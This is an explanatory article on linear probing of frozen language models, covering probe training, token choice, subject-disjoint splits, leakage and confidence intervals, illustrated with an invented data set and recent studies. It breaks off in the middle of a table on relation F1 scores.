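# Linear probes on frozen language models: reading domain, relation and nuisance attributes for unseen subjects

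## What is a linear probe, and what are subject, domain, relation and nuisance?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations and predicts some property of the input the network is processing. Researchers use probes to find out what information they can recover from a given point in the network's computation. The network is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe is trained. Given a language model's activations on a question about a country, a person or a company, a probe might predict which kind of thing the question is about, what information is requested, or merely how the question is phrased. A good score is more informative when the probe also succeeds on countries, people and companies that were absent from its training examples.

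The first probing papers were perhaps Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015), according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022). Both trained classifiers on word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier at every layer of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many locations.

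Current uses of probes vary widely. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a document is relevant to a search query, and tests them in languages other than the training language. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a nine-way probe identifies which sentence the experimenters injected into a model's activations, and the model must answer the same question.

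### Facts, wordings and an example data set

Studies of factual knowledge usually split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write this as a tuple (s, r, o) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the subject is France, the relation is "capital" and the object is Paris. The prompt "The capital of France is" gives the model the subject and the relation, and the model has to continue with the object.

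The domain is the kind of thing the subject is, such as a country for France or a company for Toyota. A nuisance attribute is a property of the input that may be correlated with the property the probe is supposed to predict but is distinct from it. Examples are the length of the subject's name and the wording of the input. Wording is easy to confuse with the relation, and probing work needs to distinguish them. For example, "is located in" and "is situated in" are two wordings of one relation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) treats them as paraphrases, though for convenience it often uses the letter r for both the relation and the text that expresses it.

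An invented example data set has 200 subjects, 50 in each of four domains. Each domain has three relations of its own.

| Domain | Example subject | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | capital, currency, continent |
| Person | Marie Curie | birthplace, occupation, native language |
| Company | Toyota | headquarters, founder, industry |
| Film | Seven Samurai | director, release year, original language |

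Every relation appears in the same five wordings. For France and its capital they are:

- "The capital of France is"
- "Name the capital of France. Answer:"
- "Fill in the capital of France:"
- "France's capital is"
- "For France, the capital is"

With 200 subjects, three relations per subject and five wordings, there are 3,000 prompts. There are 750 prompts for each of the four domains, 250 for each of the 12 relations and 600 for each wording. Because the classes within each attribute are equally large, chance accuracy is 25% for domain, 8.3% for relation and 20% for wording.

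Domain and relation are not independent, because each relation occurs in only one domain. A prompt that asks for a capital, for example, must concern a country. Knowing the domain only narrows the relation to three options, so a probe that could recover only the domain would have to guess among them and would score 33.3% on relation, four times chance. Wording gives no information about domain or relation, because all five wordings occur equally often with every subject and every relation. Whether an attribute counts as a nuisance depends on the question, so wording is the target when a probe is trained to predict it.

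### How a prompt becomes activations

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer after another. If h(i, ℓ) is the vector at token position i after layer ℓ, the update is

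h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ).

The term a comes from the attention part of the layer, which gathers information from several positions. The term m comes from a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The vector h(i, ℓ) is the activation at token i and layer ℓ. It is also called the hidden state, residual-stream state or representation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representation" and "activation" interchangeably. The model in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation, so a prompt of seven tokens would produce 196 activations, not counting the initial embeddings.

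Most current language models that generate text are causal, so attention at position i covers only positions 1 to i. In the equations that Geva and colleagues give, a mask adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, and the softmax then gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. The mask is needed because the model learns by predicting the next token, and attention to later positions would reveal that token.

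It follows that an activation at position i cannot depend on any later token, at any layer. The initial vector at i depends only on token i and its position. If the activations up to position i depend only on tokens 1 to i at one layer, they also do at the next, because attention at these positions uses only those activations and the feed-forward network processes each position separately. The activation at "France" is therefore the same vector in "France's capital is" and "France's currency is".

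### The probe and its training

To train a probe, the researcher fixes a layer and a token position. Each prompt then contributes one activation h and one label y, for instance "country". The multinomial logistic probe computes

p(y|h) = softmax(Wh + b).

Here W is a matrix with one row of d weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. The score of class k is the sum of the coordinates of h weighted by row k, plus the constant for that class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probe predicts the class with the highest probability. The boundary between classes j and k is where their scores are equal, (w_j − w_k)·h + (b_j − b_k) = 0. This boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, so the probe is linear.

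Training looks for the W and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ|hₙ) + λ‖W‖²

over the N training prompts. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ, and it discourages large weights. Alain and Bengio trained with cross-entropy and pointed out that the problem is convex, so that there are no local minima in which the fit could get stuck. They gave no penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) states the penalised objective for two classes and sets the strength of the penalty on separate development data.

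The penalty matters because probes have many weights and few examples. With 1,024 coordinates, a domain probe for the invented data set has 4,100 adjustable numbers and a relation probe has 12,300, but there are only 200 distinct subjects. Probes often have even fewer examples per weight. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, which will fit its training data perfectly whether or not the activations contain any signal. Accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that an attribute is decodable. An attribute is decodable when a probe predicts it on data that was not used in training the probe.

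Recent set-ups are fairly similar in the remaining details. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) and *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) both standardise the activations so that all coordinates have comparable scales, and both use a moderate penalty (C = 1 and C = 0.5, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength). Without standardisation, the penalty would fall more lightly on coordinates that vary widely, since these need only small weights.

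Researchers fit a separate probe at each layer they examine. The probes in *Beyond Fixed Directions* share no parameters across the 28 layers, so any similarity between two of them has to come from the activations. Accuracy plotted against depth often peaks somewhere in the middle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work on a 28-layer model in which probes for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy did best at the 15th layer.

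If a researcher tries 28 layers on the test data and reports the highest score, that score is too favourable because the researcher also used the test data to choose the layer. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* chooses both the layer and the penalty on validation data, and shows the best test score only as an upper bound. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* avoids the choice by reporting every layer.

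### Which token to read

Researchers usually look for information about a subject at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues note that this is the only subject position from which attention reaches the whole name. At "Piet", for example, the model has not yet processed the tokens that identify which Pietro is meant. Meng and colleagues found evidence that the last position matters for the model's answers. They corrupted the subject's embeddings in 1,000 factual prompts to GPT-2 XL, which lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last subject token after layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 points.

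The accuracy of a relation probe at the last subject token is limited. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) points out that this token cannot attend to relation words that come after it. Two of the five invented wordings, covering 1,200 prompts, put the name first. In each of these wordings, the three prompts about a subject have the same text up to the end of the name. They therefore produce the same activation there, and the probe must give all three the same answer. At most one of the three can be right, or 400 of the 1,200. Even with a perfect score on the other 1,800 prompts, the probe cannot exceed 2,200 out of 3,000, or 73.3%, in any causal model and at any layer. Without knowing this, someone might take a score of 70% to mean that the model represents relations poorly.

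However, the name-first wordings have an advantage for domain because no relation word appears before the end of the name, so a domain probe has to rely on the name. In "The capital of France", the word "capital" already indicates the domain before the name appears.

The last token of the prompt avoids the limit, since attention from there covers the whole prompt, and it is also where the model produces its answer. Information reaches this token at different layers. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and the critical layers came earlier. A relation probe at the last prompt token may therefore succeed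 at layers where a probe for facts about the subject still fails. The experiment did not test this directly, because it measured what the answer depended on, and a probe may pick up information that the answer does not need.

One disadvantage of using the last prompt token is that it varies between wordings. Three of the five invented wordings end in "is" and two end in a colon, so a wording probe that could distinguish only these two tokens would score 40%, twice chance. The final token may hardly matter for other targets. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for whether a statement is true had nearly the same weights, up to scale, whether the text ended in a period or a colon, especially in later layers.

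A third option is to average the activations over all tokens, or over those of interest. The evidence for this is mixed. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 ways of choosing or combining tokens on 17 concepts in three models. The last token scored an AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.764, and the best method, a hierarchical average, scored 0.780. For concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113. However, most of the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, and averaging has much less to offer on a seven-token prompt. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found the last token generally better in deeper layers, with a possible advantage for the average in earlier ones. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), averaging over the task's tokens did visibly worse than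 using the last tokens of the prompt in the one model where they were compared.

No position is best for every target, and a probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing the position and layer it came from. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only relative to a particular model, location, feature and data set.

### What "held out" means

A held-out subject is one that never appears in the probe's training data. If France is in the test set, no prompt about France, in any wording, was used to fit W or b. However, France almost certainly appeared many times in the language model's pretraining text, and whatever the model learned about it is in the model's weights before anyone trains a probe. A correct domain prediction for France therefore shows that a rule fitted to other subjects also works on the model's activation for France, but not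 how the model would handle a country absent from its pretraining text.

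## Why must a probe be tested on subjects it was not trained on?

A random split of the prompts almost never keeps a subject out of training. Suppose a researcher picks 80% of the 3,000 invented prompts at random for training and tests the probe on the other 600. Each subject has 15 prompts, so for a test prompt about France, an average of 11.2 of the other 14 prompts about France are in the training set. The chance that none are is less than one in a billion. A probe could therefore score well on domain by learning separately that France is a country, that Toyota is a company, and so on for each subject. Its score would not show whether it can read the domain of a subject it was not trained on.

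For a probe that reads the last subject token, some of the siblings are exact copies, because the two name-first wordings give the same activation there whatever the relation. About 96% of the test prompts in these wordings have a copy in the training set with the same domain label. These wordings make up 40% of the data, so about 38% of the test activations were already used to fit the probe.

A linear probe can easily memorise the labels of its training subjects, because there are far fewer subjects than activation coordinates. If the activations for each subject lie close together, the probe could learn an arbitrary label for every subject and still be right on new prompts about the same subjects. Control tasks, which assign labels at random, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. In a subject-disjoint split, no test subject appears in the training set, so memorised labels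 do not help.

This problem predates the probing of large language models. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that receive the vectors of two words, such as "cat" and "animal", and decide whether the first is a kind of the second. If nearly all the training pairs that contain "animal" are positive, the classifier can learn to answer yes whenever it sees "animal", without comparing the two words. It would then probably accept "sofa" and "animal" as well. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation. To prevent it, they split the vocabulary so that the training and test pairs had no words in common. A subject-disjoint split likewise ensures that no subject appears in both the training facts and the test facts.

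### Which split excludes which shortcut

Researchers can hold out larger units than subjects, or different ones. The table lists five splits, roughly from the weakest to the strictest.

| Split | What is absent from training | Shortcut that no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| By row | The test prompt | Recalling that one prompt |
| By subject | Every prompt about the test subject | Recalling the subject's label |
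| By word root | Every subject whose name shares a root with the test subject's | Recognising part of the name |
| By wording | Every prompt in the test wording | Relying on a familiar phrase |
| By whole domain | Every subject of the same kind | Relying on features peculiar to that kind |

For the invented data set, a split by subject might put 160 subjects in the training set and 40 in the test set, with ten test subjects from each domain. A purely random draw could leave few films to test on. Splitting by subject does not remove correlations that hold across subjects. If film titles are longer than country names among the training subjects, they are probably longer among the test subjects too, so a probe could use length to tell films from countries in both sets.

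Names can also share words. Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea are four subjects, so a split by subject can put three of them in the training set and the fourth in the test set. A probe that had only learned to associate the token "Guinea" with countries would still get the fourth one right. Splitting by word root keeps all four in the same set. This is most useful when names contain words that hint at the answer, such as "Bank" and "Motors" in company names.

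Splitting by wording tests whether the probe still works when a request is phrased in a new way. Used alone, it is a weaker test than splitting by subject, because the same subjects, such as France, appear in both the training and test sets. To test new subjects and new wordings together, a researcher can train on 160 subjects in four wordings and test on the other 40 subjects in the fifth. That leaves 1,920 training prompts and only 120 test prompts. The other 960 prompts go unused because they combine a training subject with the test wording or a test subject with a training wording.

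The strictest split in the table, which holds out a whole domain, is impossible for some targets. It cannot test a domain probe, because if no film appears in training, the probe has no "film" class to predict. It also cannot test a relation probe on the invented data set, because each relation occurs in only one domain. Holding out a domain makes sense for labels that all domains share, such as wording or whether the model's answer is correct.

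*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used this split to test detectors of wrong answers. The detectors were trained on ScientistQA, a set of questions in which the model picks one of two scientists, and then applied unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. With a Llama model, a small neural network trained on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.657 on ScientistQA and 0.612 on the new domains. Another detector based on internal representations rose from 0.646 to 0.753, and the paper's own method, which removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the answer changes, rose from 0.794 to 0.931. Novelty is unlikely to make a task easier, so the new questions were probably easier for these two detectors in some other way. The comparison shows that the detectors transfer, but not how much any of them had memorised about scientists. Measuring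 that requires keeping the questions the same and changing only the split.

### Why leakage raises some scores and lowers others

The effect of a leak depends largely on whether siblings have the same label. On a random split of the invented data, a probe that can recognise only the subject of a prompt would get the domain right almost every time, since all 15 prompts about France have the label "country". For relation, the best it could do in training is to predict whichever of the three relations has the most training prompts for each subject, but that relation also has the fewest prompts left for the test. Its expected accuracy on relation is therefore about 11%, compared with 33.3% for a probe that can recognise only the domain.

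*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports a case in which splitting the data at random lowered a probe's accuracy. The data came from NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with passages in which the correct answer has been replaced by another of the same type, so that the passage contradicts what the model has learned. Each example has one version with a conflict and one without. Yen trained a logistic regression on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to distinguish the two versions. When the rows were split at random, a test row often had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. When both versions of each example were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

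Because the two classes are equally large, a probe that had learned nothing would score close to the chance level of 0.5. A score of 0.244 is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the split. Leaks that raise a score are harder to notice because researchers hope for high scores.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) found that leakage made almost no difference to probe scores. The authors generated 1,400 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, inserted an error into an earlier step of some solutions, and trained probes to detect the error in five models (counting one model with and without extended reasoning as two). The AUROC was between 0.991 and 0.997 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where versions of the same problem could fall on both sides of the split, and between 0.992 and 0.998 when all versions of a problem stayed in one fold. No model's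 score changed by more than 0.003. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which folds were used to choose the layer, but with scores this close to 1, that choice cannot have hidden much of an effect from leakage.

Two features of the design probably explain the result. First, every problem appears both clean and corrupted, so recognising the problem does not reveal the label. Yen's pairs shared this feature, but the 0.56 shows that at layer 8 that probe had little to learn besides the individual problems. Second, Goel and colleagues tested layers where the signal was strong enough to separate the classes almost perfectly, so the probe could fit the data with little reliance on anything specific to one problem.

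They also held out each of their five error types in turn, for instance testing on off-by-one answers after training on the other four types, which included wrong units and wrong operators. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and model. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the surface marks of one type of error. It is weaker evidence that they work on new problems, because they pooled the clean solutions across these splits, so the training data may have included clean versions of the test problems.

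*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that leakage inflated results in its own earlier versions and in an earlier paper by Kirin. Each source item produced several rows, and a random split put rows from the same item in both the training and test sets. The scorer also learned to favour whichever answer came first, which raised the results too, so it is unclear how much of the inflation came from leakage.

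In one later case, a probe that ranks candidate answers picked a best one 66.9% of the time, where chance is about 28%. However, 195 mathematics items had crossed the train-test split because their ID numbers collided. Without them, the figure is 62.7%. Kirin also changed how ties were scored, which accounts for 0.6 to 0.8 points of the difference, and removing the items may have changed how hard the test was. The leak can therefore explain at most about 3.6 points.

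A grouped split keeps subjects separate only if the list of groups assigns each subject to a single group. If a data set had separate entries for "Toyota" and "Toyota Motor Corporation", a program could put one in training and the other in the test set and still report that no subject appeared in both.

### Choosing the right unit

A split can keep the prompts in the training and test data separate while other items, such as the subjects being classified, appear in both. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for the catalogue identifier of a described cyberattack technique or software weakness, and tried to detect identifiers that the models had made up. They kept all responses to a prompt in the same fold. However, the same identifier could appear in responses to different prompts, and therefore in different folds, and whether it exists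 does not depend on the prompt.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier given only the identifier's text had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.944 for a probe on the hidden states. Some of the classifier's performance may come from patterns that would also work for new identifiers, such as implausible numbers, since it used fragments of the text as well as whole words. But memorisation is an obvious possibility. In a variant where the probe was used on a short statement about each identifier, roughly 94% of the test statements had appeared word for word in training. Li and colleagues say their data do not support an estimate for unseen identifiers.

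Li and colleagues had planned a stricter split for this purpose. If one response mentions identifiers A and B, both must go on the same side of the split, and if another response mentions B and C, C must go there too. Such chains can link most of the data, so they decided in advance to give no estimate if the largest chain covered more than 20% of the records or if there were fewer than 25 separate chains. A split by word root can have the same problem when many names share words.

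Sometimes the language model itself should be held out of the probe's training. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of five secret words, to use the word without saying it. A probe was then used to identify the word, or recognise the original model, from activations averaged over the response. Mean accuracy was above 98% in every setting, compared with 16.7% for chance, including on responses to unrelated prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?".

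However, activations from the same copy appeared in both training and test folds. Fine-tuning may leave a recognisable signature on each copy, regardless of its word. A probe could learn 20 signatures and the word that goes with each, just as it could learn 200 subjects and their domains. The authors acknowledge that the accuracy may reflect these signatures as well as the word.

Training on some copies for each word and testing on others would fix this. Bersia and Gaintseva partly do so in a second experiment, where they trained probes on copies made with one fine-tuning method and data mixture and tested them on copies made with others. They report that the probes still identified the secret word across many of these conditions, which makes signatures less likely to explain the whole result. But they left out the unrelated prompts, where a high score is most surprising.

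### From training to a test score

A procedure that avoids these leaks for the invented data set has five steps:

1. Divide the subjects into 120 for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing, with equal numbers from each domain. All 15 prompts about a subject go with it.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the training subjects, and use these values to standardise all three sets.
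3. Fit a probe on the training subjects for every layer and penalty under consideration, and keep the combination that does best on the validation subjects.
4. Score that probe once on the test subjects.
5. Resample the test subjects to obtain a confidence interval.

Li and colleagues follow the second step strictly. They don't use the test folds to compute the means and standard deviations or to choose the penalty. Standardising on all the data would not reveal any labels, so it would usually do little damage, but it is just as easy to avoid.

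Keeping the validation subjects out of training matters more. If the validation set contains siblings of training prompts, memorised labels will be correct there, and a weak penalty that permits memorisation may look best. The researcher would then choose a probe that does poorly on new subjects, which would lower the final test score even though the test set was clean. The leak can also distort the choice of layer, and Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split cannot be relied on to choose one.

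Even with a clean split, the layer that works best on one dataset may do worse on another. With the NQ-Swap pairs kept together, Yen's probe averaged 0.88 accuracy at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. Yen then applied it to a new task, in which the model rewrote biographies containing an altered year and either restored the true year or copied the false one. The probe distinguished these two cases with an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Random directions could score up to about 0.91 at layer 28, so the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. If a probe is meant to read new subjects in new wordings, its validation set should contain both.

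Another option is to fix the layer in advance. Li and colleagues always read the activations at 70% of the model's depth, though a different layer might have worked better.

### How much evidence 600 prompts provide

The 40 test subjects have 600 prompts between them, but these are not 600 independent trials. If the probe mistakes one film for a person in one prompt, it is likely to do so in others. Let m be the number of prompts per subject and ρ the correlation between the probe's being right on one prompt and on another about the same subject. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the sum of one subject's m results is

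mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m−1)ρ].

With independent prompts it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect,

D = 1 + (m−1)ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.5. With 15 prompts per subject, D = 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, so the 600 prompts carry as much information about accuracy as 75 independent ones. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 75), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 90% plus or minus 6.8 points. Treating the prompts as independent would give plus or minus 2.4 points. With that narrower interval, a second probe with 86% accuracy would look clearly worse, even though the difference could well be due to which 40 subjects were in the test set.

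The correlation ρ depends on the target and the token. For a domain probe at the last subject token, it may be well above 0.5, because the probe makes the same prediction there for all of a subject's name-first wordings. If ρ were 1, the 600 prompts would be equivalent to 40 independent ones, and the interval would be plus or minus 9.3 points.

A subject-level bootstrap gives an interval without the need to estimate ρ. The researcher draws 40 subjects at random, with replacement, from the 40 test subjects, including all of a subject's prompts each time it is drawn, and computes the accuracy. After several thousand draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the accuracies form the interval. The method also works for scores such as AUROC, for which the simple formula does not hold. Li and colleagues made 20,000 draws from 1,508 groups of responses, one group for each prompt, and Kirin resamples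 questions for the same reason.

Resampling groups instead of rows makes little difference when the groups are small. One of Yen's comparisons had 67 positive cases from 63 people, or about one each. The interval for the AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 when Yen resampled people and 0.863 to 0.940 when Yen resampled rows. This agrees with the formula, in which D is 1 when m is 1.

This kind of bootstrap keeps the trained probe fixed, so the interval leaves out the variation from training on different subjects. That variation can be considerable. When Yen retrained the NQ-Swap probe on 20 different splits, the standard deviation of its AUROC on the new data ranged from 0.01 to 0.10 across layers.

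The standard error of 3.5 points also gives a rough estimate of how much choosing a layer on the test subjects inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose that probes at all 28 layers had a true accuracy of 90% and that their errors were independent. The best of the 28 scores would be about two standard errors too high on average, so the researcher would report roughly 97%. Neighbouring layers often make the same mistakes, which makes the real bias smaller, but the reported accuracy would still tend to be too high.

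More prompts per subject would hardly narrow the interval. With ten wordings instead of five, the 40 test subjects would have 1,200 prompts and a design effect of 15.5, so the prompts would count as 77 independent ones instead of 75. No number of wordings could raise this figure above 80 if ρ stayed at 0.5. Doubling the number of test subjects to 80, with five wordings, would raise it to 150. Cross-validation also increases the number of test subjects, without new data. With five folds of 40 subjects, each subject is in the test set once, and the 3,000 prompts count as 375. The interval shrinks to about plus or minus 3 points, though this is approximate because the five probes share much of their training data. The layer and penalty must then be chosen again for each fold, using only the other 160 subjects.

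## Can domain and relation be read for unseen subjects?

A domain probe is most informative at the last subject token of a name-first wording such as "France's capital is", because no relation word that could reveal the domain comes before that token.

### Reading the domain from a name

Much of the evidence on domain comes from named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and labelling them as people, places or organisations. *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models* (Schouten, Bloem and Vossen, 2022) trains a classifier at each layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, to predict which tokens of a news article belong to a name. It concludes that the model identifies names both before and after fine-tuning. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) cites more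 recent entity probes and describes entity representations as "well localized and readily probeable".

This is indirect evidence about domain for unseen subjects. Recognising that "Toyota" is a name is easier than recognising that it is a company. Schouten and colleagues used CoNLL-2003, a news dataset that splits its training and test sets by article, not by name, so "Germany" can appear in both. DistilBERT also attends to the text on both sides of a name, so a classifier could rely on a neighbouring phrase such as "shares in".

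Classifying an entity from its name alone is a stricter test. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Biswas and colleagues that sorted entities into 14 types using only the embeddings of their names. BERT's embeddings gave the lowest accuracy of the models compared, so a model can do well on many language tasks without making an entity's type easy to read from its name.

The activation at a name also contains more than the name's type. Schouten and colleagues replaced the names in news articles and measured how well a fine-tuned DistilBERT recognised the topic. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.4% when they replaced the names with random tokens, and to 76.0% when they used other names chosen at random. They then tested replacements of the same type as the original names, and concluded that type alone could not explain how names affected the model's predictions.

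The input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before the first layer, may already contain some information about domain. The token "Motors" has the same embedding in every company name. The embeddings of "France" and "Peru" may also be similar, because the model learned both from similar sentences. To measure how much the layers add, a researcher can train the same probe for the same subjects using the average of each name's input embeddings. If that probe scored 85% and the best layer 95%, the layers would add only ten points. The average is a fairer comparison than the last token's embedding alone, because a fragment such as the "nea" of Pietro Mennea carries little information by itself.

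Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues found a probable case of this in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026). Their probes for family relations did comparatively well even in shallow layers, while probes for most other relations needed deeper ones. They suggest that the vocabulary embeddings already contain the gender cue in first names. Knowing that Amelia is female, for example, rules out "father of" without any processing of the sentence.

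A domain probe cannot label a domain that is missing from its training data, but a researcher can hold out part of a domain. With the invented data, the researcher could train the probe without any African countries and then test whether it still labels them as countries. A probe that had learned features typical of European and Asian countries might fail this test, even though it had passed a random split by subject. It is better to hold out each region in turn, because one region is a small test set. With 12 African countries and 90% accuracy, the 95% interval would be roughly plus or minus 17 points if the probe got the prompts about each country either all right or all wrong.

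Holding out a category can also matter for relations. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for a single direction in LLaMA-2-7B's embeddings that separates part–whole pairs from other pairs, and found one only within particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals. A probe trained on the parts of vehicles might therefore fail on the parts of mammals.

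### Three ways to name the relation without representing it

In the invented data set, knowing only the domain is enough to score 33.3% on relation, so a relation score should be compared with that figure as well as with chance (8.3%). For example, a score of 70% on held-out subjects is 67% of the way from chance to a perfect score, but only 55% of the way from 33.3%. The simplest way to remove the advantage of knowing the domain is to train and test a separate relation probe within each domain, where chance is 33.3%.

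Even within a domain, a probe could distinguish relations by the kind of answer they require. Questions about a country in the invented data set ask for a city, a currency or a continent, and a probe could tell these apart at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. Domain and kind of answer together identify all 12 relations. To separate the relation from the kind of answer, the data set would need relations with the same domain and kind of answer, such as place of birth and place of death, or director and lead actor.

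The prompt also states the relation in words. All five wordings about France's capital contain the word "capital", and each of the other relations has its own word or phrase. A short program that searches for these 12 expressions would classify every prompt correctly, for any subject, without a language model. A perfect score at the last token therefore shows at least that information about the expression reached that token. It does not show whether the probe would recognise the same request phrased without that expression.

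The order of the words provides a negative control, a test that should fail if the experiment is sound. In a name-first wording, a relation probe at the last subject token has to give the same answer to all three questions about a subject. One of the three is right if the predicted relation belongs to the subject's domain, and otherwise none is. The accuracy is therefore

accuracy = d / 3,

where d is the proportion of subjects for which the predicted relation belongs to the correct domain. It can exceed chance because of the domain, but it cannot exceed 33.3% at any layer or with any kind of probe.

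A higher score at this position means something is wrong with the data or the code. Suppose a researcher keeps only the questions that the language model answers correctly. If 30 countries keep all three questions and the other 20 keep only the capital question, 110 combinations of country and relation remain, and 50 of them concern capitals. A probe that always answers "capital" for a country would score 45.5% without any information about the question. Reading the activation a few tokens too late would also raise the score, because the probe could detect the word "capital" itself.

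### Relations that the sentence expresses

Popovič and Färber tested relation probes on ordinary sentences instead of fixed templates. They used the validation set of FewRel, which has 700 sentences for each of 16 relations, and tested three Llama models and one Qwen model with one to eight billion parameters. In ordinary sentences, the words that express the relation may come after the object, so a causal model has not yet processed them when it reaches the object. They therefore gave the model the whole sentence with blanks for the subject and object, then had it repeat the sentence with the blanks filled in. The probe read the activations just before the object in the repeated sentence, when the model had processed everything except the object.

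The probe's input came from the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Each head h computes weights over the earlier tokens j and adds its own vector to the activation at token t:

Δₕ(t) = Wₕ Σⱼ Attnₕ(t, j) Vₕ(j).

Attnₕ(t, j) is the head's weight on token j, Vₕ(j) is the vector it takes from that token, and Wₕ is a matrix that converts the result to the size of the activation. Popovič and Färber treated each coordinate of each head's vector as a possible input and used only the training sentences to select 3,000 coordinates per relation.

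Each round of the main test drew five relations and five training sentences for each. The probe learned from these 25 sentences and then classified new ones. The table gives the range of mean accuracy across the four models, where chance is 20%.

| Input to the probe | Five training sentences per relation | One training sentence per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Each head's vector | 89.7–91.1% | 37.6–42.8% |
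| Whole attention output | 75.1–86.8% | 58.6–65.9% |
| Only what each head takes from the last subject token | 64.6–65.3% | 28.4–29.5% |

The separate heads gave the best results with five training sentences per relation, but the whole attention output did much better with one. Coordinate selection probably contributes to this reversal. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, each with 32 heads of 2,048 coordinates, for a total of about a million. With one sentence for each of five relations, an irrelevant coordinate has a one in five chance of ranking the correct sentence first, so about 210,000 coordinates could appear perfect by luck. With five sentences per relation, the chance of a perfect ranking falls to 1 in 53,130, so only about 20 coordinates would appear perfect by luck. The whole attention output has far fewer coordinates to choose from.

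The bottom row shows that the probe gets much of its information about the relation from tokens other than the subject, as expected when the rest of the sentence expresses the relation. Other methods do better on FewRel, exceeding 97% accuracy even on a harder version of the task. The probes' advantage is that each prediction can be traced to particular heads and tokens.

Popovič and Färber do not report a subject-disjoint split, but memorised subjects are unlikely to explain much of the result because each relation has only five training sentences. If a subject appeared in five of a relation's 700 sentences, a test sentence about it would have only about a 3% chance of sharing that subject with a training sentence, so the small training set limits overlap almost as well as a deliberate split would.

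### Which relations are easy

The scores were lower and more uneven when the probe had to choose among all 16 relations. Average F1 ranged from 66.8% to 72.1% across models. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions of a relation that are correct with the share of that relation's examples that it finds. The next table shows nine relations for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. "Distinct objects" is the number of different answers to the relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts. "Links per pair" is the average number of Wikidata properties that connect a subject and object of that relation.

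| Relation | F1 | Distinct objects | Links per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 99.2% | 88 | 1.00 |
| Voice type | 90.7% | 96 | 1.01 |
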